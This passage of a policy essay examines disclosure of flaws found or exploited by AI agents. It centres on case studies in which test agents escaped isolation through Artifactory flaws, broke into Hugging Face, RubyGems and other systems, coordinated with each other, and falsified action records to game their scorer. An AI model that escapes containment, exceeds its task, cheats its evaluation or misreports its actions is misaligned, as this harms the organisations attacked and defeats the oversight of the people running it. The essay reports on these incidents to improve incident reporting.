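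It is also hard to say when a developer has fixed such a weakness. Suppose a disguised request gets a harmful answer in 8 of every 100 attempts, and more training reduces this to 1 in 100. That is a large improvement, but an agent that tries 100 times still has a 63 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A useful report should therefore give the number of both attempts and successes. The developer can also limit repeated attempts or add a separate filter that checks the model's answers, which may protect users better than another round of training.

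The same weakness can affect many companies. Models from different developers often go through similar safety training, and Zochi's method worked on several of them. Other businesses also build products on top of those models. Someone who reports the weakness to only one developer may leave the other companies exposed, but telling dozens makes a leak more likely. If people have downloaded a model, its developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone use it.

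*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI that borrows from software security. It recommends a standard report form and clear rules for researchers, so that developers can more easily reproduce a problem and judge its severity. It also recommends that AI companies accept a broad range of reports, beyond ordinary security bugs, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. The paper calls for better ways to pass a report to everyone the flaw might affect.

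The last proposal would help most with shared weaknesses. A coordinator could send the same test to several developers and let each check its own models, so the finder wouldn't have to guess which ones were vulnerable. Because the coordinator would then hold a valuable collection of unrepaired weaknesses, it would need to guard the collection carefully and limit what each recipient sees. It would also need a disclosure rule for downloaded models that doesn't require every copy to be safe first, since some copies never will be.

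The finder can reduce the information hazard by describing the general weakness separately from the exact wording that exploits it. Other developers can learn a lot from the type of failure, how often it occurred and which defences reduced it. They may need the exact wording for testing, but the public usually doesn't. As with cryptography, though, even a general description could let a capable agent recreate the attack.

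The following table applies the four questions to each field, with ordinary software for comparison.

| | Ordinary software | Biology | Cryptography in use | AI model safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | Screening software can improve, but some diseases have no vaccine or cure | New methods exist, but they can't protect messages that someone has already recorded | Usually only a partial one, through training, filters and limits on use |
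| Who can apply it? | Maintainers write it and users install it | Screening providers and DNA companies; vaccines need researchers, manufacturers and health services | Every organisation that runs an affected system, often with its suppliers | The developer, for models it hosts; each user, for downloaded copies |
| How fast? | Days to months, though some users never update | Ten months of private work in the Microsoft case; often years for a vaccine | Months for some AI companies; up to 2035 for US agencies | Sooner for a filter than for retraining; perhaps never for downloaded copies |
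| Does the finding help defenders more? | Usually, once a patch is ready | A summary does after the screening update; detailed methods may help attackers more | A warning probably does; a working attack would not until most systems have switched | The type of weakness often does; the exact wording mostly helps attackers |

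## Who must report when an agent has used the weakness it found

Disclosure rules are written for people who look for weaknesses, who usually know when they have found one and can decide whom to tell. But an AI research agent can also come across a weakness while pursuing some other goal and use it immediately. The company running the agent may not realise there is anything to report, even after the agent has harmed someone.

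After an agent breaks into a system, several parties need different information. The maker of the flawed software needs the technical details to write a patch. The organisation whose systems the agent entered needs to know which accounts and machines to check, ideally within hours, because the agent may still have access. The public needs to know that a break-in happened, but can wait for the technical details until a patch is out. The company running the agent has a reason to keep quiet that an ordinary finder lacks, because any report would mean admitting that its agent broke in somewhere.

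### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face discovered an attack by an AI agent before OpenAI knew that the agent was its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

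Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's July announcement (OpenAI, 2026). They turned a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal into a base for the attack. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in a security test, and decided not to stop the test |
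| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over its copy of Artifactory, and reported the flaw to JFrog |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them because of the attack |
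| 21 July | OpenAI publicly announced that its models were responsible |
| 27–28 July | JFrog announced a fix, and OpenAI named Artifactory and mentioned the other accounts |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July by asking the victim, Hugging Face, for help. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, nine days after the break-in began. Eight of those days had passed before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. A law requiring OpenAI to notify the victim within 24 hours of discovering its role would not have made the notification any earlier.

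Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Until 20 July, Hugging Face investigated the attack without knowing where it came from. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to an open model from Z.ai. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for approved defenders. An earlier warning could have brought that help sooner.

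### How JFrog heard and what it fixed

OpenAI's dealings with JFrog were closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July, one day after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw in Artifactory, so reporting and blocking the first one had not made it safe to continue the tests.

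On 27 July, JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced a fix for all customers. JFrog had already protected its cloud service, but customers who ran their own copies had to install an update. ToolsLib (2026) describes eight CVE records for the release that credit OpenAI's findings. JFrog called a flaw that its maker leaves unaddressed for weeks "a gift to attackers". Its own announcement came three weeks after OpenAI's first report, which is quick by the old 90-day standard but slow for a flaw an agent has already used.

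Anthropic and Google Project Zero normally give makers only seven days when attackers are exploiting a flaw. It is debatable whether a company's own agents should count as attackers. If the company has stopped the agents and knows that nothing got out, keeping the flaw secret for longer is fairly safe. OpenAI couldn't assume this, because its agents had used another company's public service to store material for attacking Artifactory. The seven-day limit seems right in such cases.

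In its first announcement, OpenAI described the type of software involved without naming Artifactory. It named the product a week later, after JFrog's fix. A company can therefore tell the public about a break-in before a patch exists, though leaving out the product's name gives little protection if only a few products fit the description.

The public records were less helpful to JFrog's customers, who would want to know which flaws the agents had exploited when deciding how urgently to update. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* names an OpenAI employee as the finder of one Artifactory flaw, but it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that neither company had confirmed whether the flaws in the new records were the ones the agents had exploited. OpenAI's August report later connected one numbered flaw to the agents.

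### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI let in three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at its offices over six days and took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

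The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI thought the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. OpenAI had published its first account one day after discovering its role. Such early accounts can easily be wrong in good faith, which is a reason to require updates rather than wait until everything is certain.

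The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, although the investigators say they disclosed anything important that it removed. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source for the dates on which its staff learned what had happened. A regulator with the power to demand records could check those dates.

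### Four months of silence about RubyGems

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI within days, but RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language, waited much longer for an explanation. On 11 and 12 May it received more than 2,000 unwanted packages and had to close new sign-ups for four days. Security companies were puzzled because the packages were collecting publicly available British local-government documents, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

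On 11 September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. The evidence was circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and agents that returned in June had requested 49 of the same files as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged in another incident. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed its agents were involved but said their tasks were benign. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had an authorised assignment, so we can infer little from a benign task about what an agent did to complete it.

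At RubyGems, the agents had used an unreported flaw to try to steal keys that let a program act on a user's account. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents succeeded. A researcher at Truffle Security independently reported the flaw on 6 July, and RubyGems fixed it three days later, according to RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026). If OpenAI had noticed and reported the attempt in mid-May, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw about eight weeks earlier.

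RubyGems may also have lost evidence because it received no warning in May. In July, it said it had found no sign that anyone had misused a key, but its logs covered only a small part of the roughly nine years for which the flaw had existed. Had it been warned in May, it would have known which days' logs to save and what to look for in them. Instead, it cancelled every key of the affected type.

OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role before the September report, according to Kitts and colleagues. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a post with the same title as their report, sees two possible explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and decided not to contact RubyGems. These call for different remedies, because a duty to notify would help with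 deliberate silence but do little if a company cannot tell what its agents have done.

### One test vendor and four announcements

It can also be unclear which company should report. Irregular, which evaluates AI models' security skills for their developers, ran tests in May in which models broke into real systems. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular about the setup. The test systems had live internet access, but the models' instructions described a simulation.

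Irregular notified the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google then made separate announcements over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular said all four developers' cases were part of the same issue.

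Constantin argues that one badly configured test is mainly a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of their models would mainly be a problem of what the models can do. That is a fair correction, although the models still had to be capable of breaking in. A joint statement in late July would have given the public a more accurate picture. If some developers needed longer to check their records, Irregular could have described the fault and said how many developers it affected without naming them.

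The companies whose systems the models had entered needed to be told privately, well before any of these announcements. With a vendor and four developers involved, each could easily assume that another had told them. Contracts for such tests should specify who notifies a victim. The vendor seems the best choice when one fault affects several developers, because it can see the whole problem.

### What policies and laws require

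Company policies cover the duty to report to a software maker fairly well, but they are much vaguer about reporting to an organisation that was harmed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of notifying its own staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the staff called in should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's plan also mentions coordinating notices to affected parties outside the company "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for them.

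Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited flaw in their product, and to send more detail within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. If the Artifactory case happened now, these duties could apply to JFrog but not to OpenAI, which was only using the product. OpenAI could still report voluntarily.

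Even JFrog's duty would be uncertain. Under the act, a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. The preamble excludes flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. OpenAI's agents were attacking its own copy of Artifactory during a test, so the duty might not apply. But nobody had authorised them to use the flaw, and they went on to attack another company. European regulators could remove the doubt by treating an agent's unauthorised use as exploitation, whatever its developer intended.

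California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers themselves to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the act lists require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the publicly known effects of the Hugging Face break-in fall far short of that.

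One category might still apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as deceiving the developer.

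A report under the California act would go to the state, not to the victim. The public is due to receive only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Data-breach laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, mostly put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who will never come forward, but an AI company often has better records of its agent's attack than the victim does.

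A better rule would require whoever runs an agent to preserve its records and contact the affected organisation within a day of having good reason to suspect a break-in. A deadline that started only once the company was certain would reward slow investigations. A company that has discovered one such incident should also have to search its older records for others. In July, that search might have led OpenAI to the RubyGems attack while RubyGems still had more of its own evidence.

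### Whether agents should report for themselves

An agent could shorten the longest delay in the Hugging Face case, the time before anyone at OpenAI noticed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. An alert from one of them could have reached staff days before 19 July. Agents could also help with the volume of material, since people could hardly have read 70,000 messages and files as they appeared.

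Most of the agents that recognised the problem joined the attack anyway, so they were unlikely to report it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some of the recorded actions, though only on a small scale. They did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. An agent's account can therefore be false either deliberately or by mistake.

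Even fairly accurate agents would raise many false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day, and ten of them break into something. If agents report 90 percent of real break-ins and wrongly report 1 percent of harmless runs, the company gets nine true reports and about 100 false ones. Its own security staff could probably check 109 alerts. Sending them directly to outside organisations would waste the time of about 100 recipients, some of whom might shut down working systems as a precaution.

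An agent that sends reports outside the company running it could also leak an unrepaired flaw. It might choose the wrong recipient, or someone who had hijacked it could supply a false address for the maker's security team. If a report is wrong or reveals too much, the recipient needs a person who can correct it, agree to an embargo and accept responsibility. The company should not be able to avoid that responsibility by blaming the agent.

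The rule that a person reviews each finding before it leaves the company deals with many of these problems, but it was designed for ordinary flaw reports. A few days of checking rarely matters when nobody is using the flaw, but can matter a great deal when an agent is already inside someone else's network. The best compromise is for agents to report internally at once, through a channel they cannot alter, and for their work to pause automatically. A person would then have a fixed number of hours to decide whether to warn anyone outside. If the reviewer could not rule out a break-in by then, the company would send a brief warning marked as unconfirmed.

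Some reports could safely go out without review. Anthropic already sends unreviewed findings to projects that have asked for them. Reports of leaked passwords and access keys are also good candidates, because the owner can easily replace them even if the warning is wrong. The code-hosting service GitHub already sends participating companies automatic warnings about such leaks. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in public view and shared them with the other agents. An automatic notice to Hugging Face that day would have arrived before the break-in began.
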